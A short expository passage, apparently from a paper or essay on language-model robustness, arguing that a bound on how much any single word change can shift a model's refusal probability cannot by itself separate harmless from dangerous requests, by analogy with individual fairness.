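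For example, suppose no single-word change may alter a model's probability of refusing by more than 0.01, and 20 such changes turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. The two refusal probabilities can then differ by at most 0.2, so the model can't reliably answer the first request and refuse the second. To do both, its refusal probability must be allowed to change by more than 0.01 for at least one of the 20 changes. Which one depends on what the words mean and what harm the answer could do. The stability conditions don't determine this, just as individual fairness doesn't determine how similar two people are.
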